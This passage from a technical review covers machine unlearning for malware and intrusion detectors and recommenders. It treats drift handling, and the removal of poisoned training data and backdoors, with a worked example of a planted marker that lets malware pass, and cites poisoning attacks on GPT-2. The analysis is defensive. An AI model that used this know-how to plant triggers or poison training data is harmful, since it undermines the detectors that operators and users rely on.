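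Thakur and colleagues ran their tests on house prices, diabetes records, artificial data and several sets of images, but not on the spam filter, the intrusion detector or any other security data. Their main result, an 82-fold speed-up, comes from a linear regression that predicts house prices from eight features. Each further removal took 2.07 milliseconds, compared with 169.54 for a full update. But linear regression fits Cao and Yang's summation form, so an operator could delete samples exactly, without needing an approximation.

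The shortcut's errors build up over repeated removals. In a network that classifies pictures of clothing, accuracy fell from 87.6% after 5 removals to 76.9% after 50. In one trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy barely changed, but a score for agreement with retraining fell from 0.92 to 0.60. A compromised sender could easily have sent more than 50 messages.

The paper also reports how often an attacker could tell that a removed sample had been in the training data, and it defines a lower score as better. The new method scored 0.66, worse than the two rival methods at 0.49 and 0.59, although Thakur and colleagues present its result as superior forgetting.

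### No documented use in live security systems

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public account of a security product or operations centre using machine unlearning on a working detector. Some companies may use it without saying so. Thakur and colleagues call their method a practical solution for production security systems, but all the results in this section come from laboratory tests on stored data.

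Such results can be a poor guide to performance on live traffic. Bouke and colleagues replayed 703,000 flows to tree-based detectors as if they were arriving live. The detectors tended to rank attacks above normal traffic, with an AUC of about 0.85, but at the threshold set beforehand they caught only 8% of the attacks. XGBoost-Forget has not been tested this way, so its accuracy of 98% or more is weak evidence of how it would perform in use.

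The closest thing to an operator's view comes from an article on privacy, *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*. Divija Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, describes unlearning there as "not yet reliable or verifiable enough to anchor compliance" and recommends leaving the record in question out of all future training instead. A security team could do the same with a poisoned flow, but the detector would keep the fault until the next retraining, which could take only seconds with XGBoost.

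Both retraining and XGBoost-Forget depend on the labels in the stored data. *Robust Industrial Cyber Physical Classification Using Neuromorphic Temporal Embeddings* calls the relabelling sabotage described earlier a "machine unlearning attack". Paphitis and colleagues found that none of the conventional classifiers they tried, including random forests, could withstand it. Rebuilding a shard from relabelled flows would carry the same risk.

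## Unlearning old data instead of retraining on a sliding window (2026)

Magalhães and colleagues tested forgetting without any new learning. *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift* (Woźniak, Klonowski and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a method called UIL, short for "unlearned and iteratively trained classifier". Whenever new data arrive, UIL makes a neural network unlearn its oldest training data and then trains it on the newest. Du and colleagues had also combined unlearning with further training, but they did so to correct single missed attacks, whereas UIL replaces old data on a schedule, whether or not anyone has found a fault in them.

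### Two ways to move the window

Both methods receive labelled data in equal-sized chunks. With a sliding window, the operator keeps the last *L* chunks. When a new chunk arrives, the operator drops the oldest, resets the model to random weights and retrains it on the whole window. Chen and colleagues similarly retrained a malware detector every month on the latest three months of apps.

UIL first trains on each chunk as it arrives, until it has seen *L* of them. After that, it unlearns the oldest chunk whenever a new one arrives. For example, if *L* is 10, when chunk 11 arrives UIL unlearns chunk 1 with a single step based on the inverse Hessian, much like the second-order update of Warnecke and colleagues. It then trains on chunk 11 alone, without revisiting chunks 2 to 10.

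The operator still has to store the old data, because UIL needs chunk 1 again ten chunks after it first arrived. In the experiments, UIL used about 188 megabytes per batch, 4% to 5% less than the sliding window's 196 to 198. UIL also needs labels for every new chunk, so it doesn't reduce labelling work.

### The cost model and the measured saving

Woźniak and colleagues estimate the cost of an update by counting gradient calculations. For a model with *p* weights and chunks of *m* samples, the costs are roughly

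sliding window: *L*·*m*·*E*_ret·*p*

UIL: ((1 + *E*_inc)·*m* + *k*·*i*)·*p*.

*E*_ret is the number of passes through the data when training from scratch, and *E*_inc is the number of passes through the new chunk. UIL also passes through the oldest chunk once to compute its gradient. It then estimates the effect of the inverse Hessian from *k* samples in *i* iterations.

The next table shows a worked example with *L* = 10, *m* = 1,000, *E*_ret = 20, *E*_inc = 2, *k* = 100 and *i* = 50.

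| Operation | Calculation | Cost per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window: retrain on ten chunks | 10 × 1,000 × 20 | 200,000 |
| UIL: gradient of the oldest chunk | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| UIL: inverse Hessian | 100 × 50 | 5,000 |
| UIL: train on the newest chunk | 1,000 × 2 | 2,000 |
| UIL: total | | 8,000 |

In this case, UIL needs 25 times less computation than retraining. This amount does not depend on the window length *L*, so the saving grows with *L*. With a window of three chunks, like Chen and colleagues' three-month window, the saving would be 7.5-fold.

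The measured saving was about threefold, with UIL taking 2.04 to 2.19 seconds per batch and the sliding window 6.27 to 6.67. This is consistent with the formulas, because their 25-fold figure depends on the settings chosen for the example. If training from scratch took 2.4 passes instead of 20, the formulas would also give a threefold saving. They also leave out fixed overhead such as loading data, and they assume that a round of the Hessian calculation takes no longer than an ordinary gradient, although it usually does. Woźniak and colleagues expect practical savings to exceed the theoretical ones, because the training method Adam should need fewer passes when it starts from a trained model. They do not put their own settings into the formulas to test this.

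### Recovery after a sudden change

Woźniak and colleagues built four image streams, each with one sudden drift, and used ResNet18, an 18-layer image-recognition network. Two streams used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One switched from clean digits to digits with heavy random noise, and the other did the reverse. The remaining two streams used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. The network had to sort the clothes into two categories, "fashionable" and "unfashionable", and the drift changed which clothes belonged to which. One category, for example, held T-shirts, pullovers, coats and sneakers before the drift, and trousers, dresses and sandals after it.

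| | Digits: noise appears | Digits: noise disappears | Clothes: categories change | Clothes: change in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks to recover, sliding window | 17.00 | 4.00 | 10.33 | 13.33 |
| Chunks to recover, UIL | 6.33 | 1.00 | 13.00 | 47.00 |
| Average deterioration, sliding window | 16.7% | 17.7% | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| Average deterioration, UIL | 4.4% | 2.7% | 7.9% | 9.7% |
| Maximum deterioration, sliding window | 69.2% | 0.4% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
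| Maximum deterioration, UIL | 53.5% | 4.9% | 47.5% | 63.2% |

UIL recovered faster than the sliding window when the noise changed and more slowly when the categories changed. The difference was small on one clothing stream and very large on the other. If each chunk held a day's data, UIL would have needed almost seven weeks to recover on the latter stream, and the sliding window about two. Although each UIL update was faster, its recovery there also took more computing time, at 96 seconds (47 updates of 2.04 seconds) compared with 84 for the sliding window (13.33 updates of 6.27 seconds).

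UIL's worst drop was smaller than the sliding window's on three of the four streams. On the fourth, where the noise disappears, the sliding window's average deterioration is far above its maximum, so at least one of those figures is probably wrong. The recovery times all end in .00, .33 or (by rounding) .67, which suggests averages over three runs, so a gap as small as the one between 10.33 and 13.00 could be chance. Woźniak and colleagues also searched for good settings for UIL but mention no such search for the sliding window.

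### Which kind of drift a new attack resembles

The experiment used no malware or network traffic, so any conclusion about attacks is an inference. The noise changed the digits' appearance but not their labels. *FARM* (2026), a paper on Windows malware, describes a similar change, called covariate drift, in which malware authors alter an existing family to evade detection. UIL's fast recovery on the digits is therefore mildly encouraging for disguised versions of known malware. But the noise was random and affected every image at once, whereas an attacker may disguise only one family and will choose the disguise that works best against the detector.

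The drift in the clothing streams is more like a familiar sign changing its meaning, as when attackers start adding a library common in harmless apps to their malware. UIL recovered slowly from one such drift, which is a reason for caution about attacks that rely on legitimate software.

An operator could look for such changes with the stability score from *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*. A statistical test shows whether each feature is associated with malware, with harmless software or with neither, first in the training data and then in a later batch. A feature scores 1 if it keeps its association, −1 if the association reverses, appears or disappears, and 0 if it has no association in either period. The stability score is the average across features. If six features out of ten keep their association, one reverses, two lose theirs and one never had any,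 the score is (6 − 3)/10 = 0.3. The reversed features are closest to the clothing experiment. Because the test is applied to each feature separately, it could miss a change in a combination of features.

Neither experiment resembles the appearance of a completely new malware family, which *FARM* calls label drift. The detector has to learn such a family from the newest chunk, regardless of what it unlearns. Like a sliding window, UIL may forget an old family that attackers later reuse.

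### Training on new data without unlearning

Woźniak and colleagues compared UIL only with the sliding window. The most informative comparison would have been with a network that trains on each new chunk and never unlearns anything. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) lists this kind of fine-tuning as one of two usual ways to update a malware detector, along with retraining from scratch. Fine-tuning would also take less computation than UIL. In the worked case, its computation per weight is 2,000, a quarter of UIL's and a hundredth of the sliding window's.

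Without this comparison, it's impossible to tell how much of the fast recovery on the digits came from unlearning. Fine-tuning alone might explain it. Just after a drift, nine of the ten chunks in a sliding window still contain old data, and the retrained model has to fit them all. UIL finishes each update by training only on the new chunk, so it favours the new data from the start. It also keeps its trained weights, while the sliding-window model starts again from random ones. The slow recovery on the clothes is equally hard to interpret, because the unlearning step might have damaged useful parts of the network, or fine-tuning might have been just as slow without it.

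The unlearning step may have had little left to remove. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two aims that researchers often confuse. Untraining reverses the effect of particular examples, and unlearning removes the whole pattern they represent. By these definitions UIL only untrains. After a sudden drift it removes the effect of chunk 1, but chunks 2 to 10 have taught the network the same outdated pattern.

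The oldest chunk's influence has probably also faded the most. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) analyses models that learn a series of tasks, with a penalty at each task for moving the weights too far. Where the loss curves upwards, each later task multiplies the limit on an old task's remaining effect on the weights by a factor *ρ*, which is less than 1. If *ρ* is 0.8, ten further tasks reduce that limit to about 11% of its original value. UIL has no such penalty, so the influence of its oldest chunk may fade even faster.

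Hu and colleagues ran the comparison that the UIL paper lacks, but for deletion requests rather than drift. They split CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, into 30 tasks and trained the last three layers of a ResNet-18 on them one after another. The model then had to forget some of the tasks. In "natural forgetting", training continued with no unlearning step. The error in the table is the distance between the final weights and those of a model retrained without the deleted tasks.

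| Method | Time | Peak memory | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 951 seconds | 932 MB | 0 |
| Natural forgetting | 261 seconds | 974 MB | 0.0835 |
| Unlearning with a detailed Hessian estimate | 269 seconds | 5,679 MB | 0.0087 |
| Unlearning with a simpler (diagonal) estimate | 284 seconds | 1,130 MB | 0.0094 |

Nearly all the time saved came from not retraining, since natural forgetting (further training without unlearning) was slightly faster than either form of unlearning. But unlearning brought the weights about nine times closer to those of the retrained model than natural forgetting did. This matters for a privacy request, but it does not show that a detector would catch more attacks.

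Two other studies suggest when training on new data is enough. *FDM* (2026), a framework for choosing how to build malware detectors, includes a test in which image-recognition networks trained on 14 malware families learned 10 more, one at a time, without full retraining. Accuracy stayed above 98.9%. The old families did not change during the test, so the networks had nothing outdated to forget.

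Many networks that learn continually keep a small store of old examples and train on them again alongside new data. When an old class changes, its stored examples become outdated and pull the network back towards the old pattern. Two of UIL's developers, Woźniak and Krawczyk, had studied this problem with other co-authors in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues, 2025). Their method replaces the changed class's stored examples with a few new labelled ones and updates the weights only through ordinary training.

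They tested this on Fashion-MNIST by scrambling the images while keeping the labels. With 500 stored images and the simplest training method, accuracy after one drift was 63.0% with the store unchanged, 84.3% after relearning the changed classes from a full set of new labels, and 86.3% after replacing the outdated images. Drift did more damage with a larger store, lowering accuracy by 18 points with 5,000 stored images, compared with 11 points with 500. An operator who trains with stored examples may therefore gain more from replacing outdated examples than from unlearning. But the method depends on noticing the drift, and Ashrafee and colleagues warn that an adversary could introduce changes gradually enough to avoid detection.

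### Errors that build up over many updates

Each UIL update starts from the model that the previous one produced, so errors can accumulate. The unlearning step removes the oldest chunk only approximately. Training on the newest chunk also weakens what the network learned from the chunks in between. Woźniak and colleagues compare UIL's weights with those of a model freshly trained on the same window, and write *δ* for the most that one update can add to the distance between them. After *L* updates, when the window contains only new chunks, the distance is at most *Lδ*. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds *β*, UIL's expected loss is then higher than the retrained model's by at most

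(*β*/2)(*Lδ*)².

With *β* = 2 and *δ* = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 for a window of 10 chunks and 0.25 for a window of 50. Because the limit grows with the square of *L*, Woźniak and colleagues recommend periodic full retraining when the window is long. They also say that UIL can run indefinitely when the window is short, but this does not follow from the bound, because errors keep adding up after the first *L* updates. After 50 updates, the same reasoning gives 0.25 even with a window of 10. The number of updates since the last full retraining matters more than the length of the window, so an operator with a short window should also plan to retrain occasionally. In the worked case, one full retraining in every 50 updates would still leave a saving of about 17-fold, down from 25-fold.

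The outlook is better while the data stay the same. Training on each new chunk then pulls the weights back towards the best solution and shrinks the error by a fraction *ημ*, where *η* is the learning rate and *μ* is the smallest curvature of the loss. If unlearning adds an error of *ε*₁ and the loss of earlier knowledge adds *ε*₂, the total settles at

[(1 − *ημ*)*ε*₁ + *ε*₂]/(*ημ*).

If both errors are 0.01, the total levels off at 0.19 when the pull is 10% per update and at 1.99 when it is 1%.

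Both arguments assume a strongly convex loss, which ResNet18 does not have. Without it, there is no single retrained model to measure UIL's distance from. The arguments also take *δ* as given, and Woźniak and colleagues do not measure it. It is probably largest just after a sudden drift, when the new chunk contradicts the chunks the network is supposed to remember. The arguments therefore explain why errors might stay small, but they don't guarantee it for the network in the experiments.

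Even in convex models, errors accumulate over successive deletions and have to be controlled. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* proves that one to three inverse-Hessian steps per deletion are enough for a certificate, with high probability on large datasets. One step is enough if the operator keeps a private copy without noise and certifies each model separately. Starting from the noisy published model adds a step, as does certifying the whole series of models together. After each step, the algorithm computes the gradient on all the remaining data. If the gradient is still too large after the last allotted step, the algorithm continues with ordinary training. In a test with 3,000 deletions from logistic regression models, only 14 needed this additional training.

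UIL has no such check. Adding one to the worked case would mean computing a gradient over the nine chunks that stay in the window. UIL's total per weight would rise from 8,000 to 17,000, still about a twelfth of the computation needed for retraining. The result would be less conclusive for a neural network.

The order of deletions may add to UIL's error. Hu and colleagues deleted the same tasks in two orders. The easier order deleted only tasks that the model had learned after the previous deletion. The other also deleted tasks learned before it, and its final error was about twice as large with the detailed Hessian estimate. UIL always deletes data learned before the previous deletion, because chunk 2 was already in the model when it unlearned chunk 1. UIL also lacks the correction that Hu and colleagues' method includes for this.

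Repeated unlearning can go badly wrong in neural networks. Park, Shin and Woo (2026), in *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, removed classes from a ResNet-18 in three rounds. With one existing method, average accuracy on the remaining classes fell from 68% after the first round to 54% and then 38%, although results varied widely between runs. Retrained models stayed near 77%. Some methods also brought forgotten classes back. After the first round of gradient ascent, the network recognised 16% of the images it was supposed to forget, and after the second round it recognised 69% of those same images. For a detector, this would mean an outdated association returning after an unrelated edit.

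Both problems can be avoided. Park and colleagues found that another existing method, SCRUB, kept accuracy at 77% to 78% on the remaining classes and at 2% or less on those forgotten in earlier rounds. Their own method did about as well on the remaining classes and kept accuracy on those forgotten earlier at zero. UIL uses none of these methods, and the experiment did not involve learning anything new between rounds.

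Srijith (2025), in *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, reports that tasks a network has unlearned can resurface when it learns later ones. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BID-LoRA*, studied a cycle similar to UIL's, in which a network repeatedly forgets ten classes, retains others and learns ten new ones. They found that simply combining existing learning and unlearning methods caused the network to gradually lose its original knowledge. Their method instead trains separate small sets of added weights for forgetting, retaining and learning. It updates about 5% of the network's weights, but it also needs a stored sample of at least 10% of the data to be retained.

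Woźniak and colleagues report UIL's accuracy but do not test whether the unlearned chunks still influenced the network. The reference for such a test must be chosen carefully because, as *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) points out, a model reflects its whole history of training and unlearning after several requests. For UIL, a reasonable reference would be a network trained from scratch on the current window, which retraining on a sliding window already produces at every step. Comparing the two networks' answers on old data would show whether an outdated pattern had survived or come back.

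The same comparison could help an operator decide when to retrain. Drift alarms like those of Berruz Chungata and colleagues would not be enough, because they respond to changes in the incoming data, and UIL's errors can accumulate even when the data stay the same. Woźniak and colleagues suggest using drift detection to pause unlearning during stable periods. This would avoid some of the error, but the skipped chunks would still affect the network until the operator removed them or their influence faded.

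## Removing poisoned data and backdoors from a trained classifier

UIL and the sliding window both learn from new labelled data as they arrive, so an attacker who can slip samples into those data can influence either method. Some poisoning, such as Cao and Yang's pollution attacks, makes a detector worse overall. A backdoor, like those Magalhães and colleagues planted in intrusion detectors, is harder to notice. Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Secure Is Forgetting?* that a backdoored model still labels clean inputs correctly and gives the attacker's chosen label only to inputs that contain a pattern called the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that get the attacker's label.

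In the earlier example of a detector with a handful of weights, malware that sends premium texts scores 2 − 1 = +1, so the detector flags it. Suppose an attacker has planted a meaningless marker in harmless training apps, and the detector has learned a weight of −4 for it. The same malware with the marker scores −3 and passes. Ordinary apps don't contain the marker, so the detector's accuracy on them doesn't reveal the problem. The attribute to unlearn is the link between the marker and harmless software. Resetting the marker's weight to zero would make the detector flag the malware again, without any new examples.

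### Poison in the retraining data

Retraining can introduce a backdoor as well as remove one. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) point out that operators retrain on samples that look different from the old data, and that poisoned samples often look different too. A drift detector may therefore select poisoned samples for the next training set. Checking the labels may not help, because a clean-label attack puts the trigger in harmless samples that are correctly labeled.

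Yudin and colleagues built neural networks with clean-label backdoors for two tasks: recognising botnet traffic, in which infected computers contact whoever controls them, and recognising Android malware from 2015 and 2016.

| | Botnet traffic | Android apps |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 8 | 4 |
| Poisoning rate | 5% of benign samples | 2% |
| Accuracy on clean data | 97.2% to 99.5% | 98.4% to 99.99% |
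| Attack success rate | 77.4% to 86.1% | 59.3% to 73.3% |

The botnet figures exclude models whose backdoor worked 75% of the time or less. Yudin and colleagues also poisoned the models beforehand and did not run a retraining cycle. The experiment therefore shows what a backdoor can do once it is in a detector, but not how often retraining would introduce one.

One defence filters inputs. It replaces some of each input's most important features with values from another sample, repeats this many times and measures the average change in the detector's malware score. These replacements tend to break a trigger, so the score should change most for poisoned samples. In one test with 100 replaced features, the score changed by about 225% for poisoned traffic, 25% to 75% for familiar traffic, and about 150% for harmless Gmail traffic that the detector had not seen in training.

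The filter worked best with a threshold of 140% to 160%. The average for Gmail falls in that range, so the filter could reject much of the new data that the detector most needs to learn from. An earlier filter by two of the same researchers did worse on unfamiliar data. It caught 96% of poisoned traffic but had an error rate of 32%, mostly from rejecting harmless traffic. The error rate rose to 72% on the Gmail samples.

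A filter can keep poisoned samples out of the next training set, but it leaves an existing backdoor in the model. An operator can remove the backdoor only by retraining on clean data or unlearning the trigger.

### Finding the trigger and unlearning it

An operator who has none of the poisoned samples can try to reconstruct the trigger from the model itself. *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2022) does this with BAERASER, which needs some clean samples but not the original training data.

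For each class, BAERASER first trains a set of small networks to generate patterns that push clean images towards that class. A carefully chosen change can get almost any single image misclassified, so BAERASER keeps a pattern only if it works on a large enough share of a batch. In a malware detector, the same method might find a genuine sign of harmless software, such as the commercial library in the earlier example, and an analyst would have to decide whether to unlearn it.

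The second step adds the recovered trigger to clean images and adjusts the weights *θ* to minimise

*α*[*L*(clean) − *L*(triggered)] + *β* Σₖ *ω*ₖ|*θ*ₖ − *θ*ₖ⁰|.

*L*(triggered) is the loss on images with the trigger, measured against the attacker's label. The minus sign makes training raise this loss (gradient ascent), which moves the model away from the attacker's label. *L*(clean) is the ordinary loss on clean images with their correct labels. Like Du and colleagues' penalty, the last term discourages changes from the original weights *θ*⁰, and *ω*ₖ is larger for weights that matter more for clean images. Unlike their method, BAERASER sets no upper limit on the triggered loss.

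Liu and colleagues tested ResNet18 networks on four image datasets. The table gives averages over three kinds of attack, each with three trigger sizes.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success before repair | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Attack success after fine-tuning | 39.8% | 46.2% | 45.5% | 49.3% |
| Attack success after BAERASER | 0.9% | 1.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
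| Accuracy before repair | 98.8% | 99.1% | 83.9% | 54.8% |
| Accuracy after BAERASER | 98.0% | 98.4% | 74.7% | 48.3% |

The paper's abstract reports an average reduction in attack success of 99%, but these figures give about 95 percentage points. The repair also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 9.2 points. The size of that loss depends on the strength of the penalty. Against one of the attacks on CIFAR-10, a very weak penalty cut attack success to 4.4% but lowered accuracy by 21 points, while a very strong one lowered accuracy by only 8.5 points but left attack success at 30.4%.

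The fine-tuning in the table also used a recovered trigger. Against the simplest of the three attacks on CIFAR-10, it did almost as well as BAERASER: the backdoor still worked 10% of the time after fine-tuning and 6% after BAERASER. Against the other two, it worked 63% of the time after fine-tuning and 9% after BAERASER. Fine-tuning repaired the flipped labels in Warnecke and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test as well as unlearning did, but a strong backdoor seems to need a more specialised method.

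Other methods also work from a small set of clean data. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats removal as a contest between finding the change to clean inputs that misleads the model most and training the model to resist that change. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* builds on the same connection between backdoors and misleading inputs. But removing a known trigger may not remove the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) found that other patterns could often still activate it.

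### When operators know only some of the poison

Analysts who find poisoned samples rarely find all of them. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) study how to remove the effect of manipulated data when only part of it is known. Retraining is no longer the right standard in this case, because a model retrained without 400 of 500 poisoned samples still learns from the other 100. Sharding has the same weakness. Magalhães and colleagues avoided the problem in their test of XGBoost-Forget by removing every poisoned flow.

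Goel and colleagues manipulated CIFAR-10 in two ways. In the backdoor test, they put a trigger on 500 training images, 1% of the total, and gave them all the same label. In the label test, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, 5,000 images altogether. They then ran each unlearning method with a random 10% to 100% of the manipulated images identified. The last column of the table shows how the repair in the backdoor test changed accuracy on images without the trigger.

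| Method | Backdoor test | Label test | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the known images | No improvement with less than 80% known | Improved steadily as the known share rose | +0.8 points |
| Fine-tuning without the known images | Poor | Better than SCRUB | +1.0 points |
| SCRUB | Poor, but better than fine-tuning | Worse than fine-tuning | +0.7 points |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) | Worked with 10% known | No improvement | −8.9 points |

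If 80% of the poisoned images are identified and removed, only 100 remain, or 0.2% of the training data. A backdoor can survive on very few samples, so an operator who removes most of the poison and retrains may gain nothing.

SSD could work with so little information because it shrinks only the weights that affect the loss far more for the known bad images than for the rest. When analysts know 50 of the 500 poisoned images, the trigger appears in all 50 but in only 450 of the other 49,950. It is therefore about 111 times as common among the known bad images, so the weights that respond to it stand out. In the example detector, shrinking the marker's weight from −4 to −0.5 would raise the malware's score from −3 to +0.5, enough for the detector to flag it.

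Swapped labels spread their damage across more of the weights than a backdoor does, so there is no small group for SSD to shrink. Goel and colleagues found ratios as high as 800 in the backdoor test but none above 200 in the label test. Mislabelled spyware in a malware detector's training data would probably be more like the label test. In that case, retraining would help more as more of the bad labels were found, while SSD might not help at all.

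On medical scans classified as showing cancer or not, SCRUB removed a backdoor even when much of the poisoned data was unknown. SCRUB pushes the model away from the answers it used to give on the known poisoned images. With ten classes, this doesn't determine which answer is right, but with two, only the correct answer is left. A detector that separates malicious from benign inputs should have the same advantage.

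These results assume that the known samples are typical of the rest. Analysts may instead find the most obvious samples and may flag clean ones by mistake, which Goel and colleagues did not test. KARMA, the search tool for spam filters, found well over 80% of the polluted emails but also flagged many clean ones.

In April 2026, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* described existing methods as degrading rapidly when less than 80% of the bad data is known. One way around this is to find more of the poisoned data. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* introduces Δ-Influence, which starts from a single input that the model misclassifies because of the poison. It alters that input and checks how the estimated influence of each training sample changes. A sharp drop identifies a sample as poisoned. Δ-Influence worked against three attacks on image classifiers, but it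 still requires retraining the model without the samples it finds.

### When operators know all of the poison

Even a complete list of poisoned samples may not be enough for unlearning to remove the poison's effects. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods with the full list and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and GPT-2, a small language model, on film reviews. No method removed every kind of poison they tried.

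In one experiment, they poisoned 1,250 training images, 2.5% of the total, to lower the network's accuracy on everything.

| CIFAR-10 network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, before any repair | 69.6% |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the remaining data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 84.2% |
| Last layers fine-tuned on the remaining data | 63.8% |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 43.3% |
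| Gradient ascent on the poison | 10.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning came closest to retraining, while gradient ascent reduced the network to chance accuracy across ten classes. SCRUB recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy, so Pawelczyk and colleagues seem too harsh when they write that it completely fails against this kind of poisoning.

Fine-tuning did much worse against targeted poisoning, which makes a network misclassify a few chosen images. It kept overall accuracy close to a retrained model's but typically failed to undo the attack. Gradient ascent helped against targeted poisoning in the image network but not against a backdoor in GPT-2. A method that works on one detector therefore needs testing again on another.

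Pawelczyk and colleagues also tested forgetting with a harmless kind of poison. They added faint random noise to some of the training images and recorded it. After unlearning, they checked whether the model's gradients still correlated with that noise. None of the methods removed all trace of it, although most did well on the more common check, a membership inference attack, which uses a model's loss on a sample to guess whether the sample was in its training data.

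Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned samples moved the weights further than random clean samples did, so undoing the change may take more steps than the budget allows. The poison also moved the weights in a direction that training on clean data hardly affects. In the example detector, an app without the marker has a value of 0 for that feature, so the slope of its loss for the marker's weight is also 0. Fine-tuning on clean apps would leave the weight at −4 however long it continued. The researchers tested both explanations on linear and logistic regression, so the explanations are less certain for whole networks.

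The second explanation also suggests why BAERASER, which trains on inputs that contain the trigger, could succeed where general methods failed. The two studies don't directly conflict, because the targeted attack on the image network used no shared trigger that anyone could reconstruct. Pawelczyk and colleagues give good evidence that an operator can't rely on a general unlearning method to repair an unknown kind of poisoning, but their evidence is weaker for a backdoor whose trigger the operator has found.

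*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports better results on CLIP, a model that links images with text. Contrary to Pawelczyk and colleagues' findings, gradient ascent on real examples of the trigger removed even BadCLIP, a backdoor designed to be hard to remove, but the result depended on stopping at the right time. When the researchers used a reconstructed trigger instead, gradient ascent often removed the backdoor but greatly reduced accuracy. Their own method, TBAR, gave steadier results as training continued. The tool they used to reconstruct triggers cannot detect BadCLIP, so an operator would need real examples of that trigger to unlearn it.

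All these repairs were made to image or text models, and Cao and Yang's exact repair of malware detectors does not apply to neural networks. For a neural network that detects malware or intrusions, retraining on data that analysts have cleaned is still the safer repair, provided they have found nearly all the poisoned data.

### Harmful deletion requests

Attackers can also misuse unlearning itself. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can contribute training data that damages the model only when a later request deletes part of it. Retraining without the deleted samples can do the same damage, so the unlearning method need not be at fault. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) extends the concern to requests that delete only clean data. According to Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, attackers may also try to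 make a model forget more than it should or to increase the computation that unlearning requires.

One survey describes several checks against malicious unlearning requests. An operator can confirm that the data named in a request were in the training set, which stops requests about invented data but not requests about samples the attacker contributed earlier. Monitoring the model for unusual behaviour during unlearning could catch some of those. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023) proposes two ways to recognise malicious requests, based on the model's inputs and outputs. Both worked in the paper's experiments, although sharding made them less effective when the unlearning was approximate.

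A security team is less exposed than a public service if only its own analysts can request deletions. But the analysts may act on reports from outside, so the team should still compare the detector before and after each edit and keep the old version in case the new one is worse. A test on known malware would reveal a general drop in detection, but it would reveal a backdoor only if some of the test samples happened to contain the trigger.

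## Removing attributes the model was never told about

Some models pick up latent attributes, as the app store's did in the earlier example. This is well studied in recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or videos. A film service typically stores a vector for each user and each film. To score a film for a user, it multiplies their two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It trains the vectors so that films the user has watched score high. The training data record only who watched or rated what, but men and women tend to watch somewhat different films, so their vectors tend to differ too.

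Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems*, measured how much the vectors reveal. An attacker trained a small neural network on the vectors and genders of 80% of the users, then used it to predict the genders of the other 20%. On MovieLens-1M, a set of a million film ratings by 6,040 people, the network reached a balanced accuracy of 76%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for men and women, so always answering "male" would score 50%.

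### Why plain retraining does not help

Retraining on the same ratings would produce vectors that reveal gender again, because the data have no gender column to delete. The operator could delete the most revealing ratings, but the evidence of gender is spread over thousands of films, and the service needs those ratings to make recommendations. Unlearning is usually judged against a model retrained without the target, so that standard isn't available here.

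In *Efficient Attribute Unlearning*, an early statement of the aim, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2022) wanted a face recognition system, for example, to keep no record of a person's age range. Formally, they asked for representations with the same distribution as those of a model that had learned everything except the attribute. They explained that nobody can build that model by deleting data, because the attribute is mixed into the same pixels as everything else. Their method removes the attribute during training, so it doesn't help with a model already in use.

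### Making two groups indistinguishable

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Making Users Indistinguishable*, were the first to remove an attribute from a recommender after training. Their method needs the user vectors and each user's gender, but not the original ratings. It adjusts the vectors *θ* to minimise

*ℓ*ᵤ + *αℓ*ᵣ,

where *ℓ*ᵤ measures how easily the two groups can be told apart, *ℓ*ᵣ measures how far the recommender has moved from its original state, and *α* sets the balance between them.

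Li and colleagues' first version of *ℓ*ᵤ added up the squared distances between every woman's vector and every man's. On MovieLens-1M, it lowered a neural network attacker's accuracy from 74.9% to 47.4% but raised XGBoost's from 73.1% to 98.3%. They found that the loss had squeezed each group's values into a narrow range. Suppose one entry of the vectors used to average 0.30 for women and 0.20 for men, with wide variation in both groups. After the edit, every woman's value might be within 0.0001 of 0.251 and every man's within 0.0001 of 0.249. A neural network receives nearly identical numbers for everyone, but XGBoost's decision trees can separate the groups by checking whether the value is above 0.250. An operator who tested only the neural attacker would have missed that the vectors revealed gender almost perfectly.

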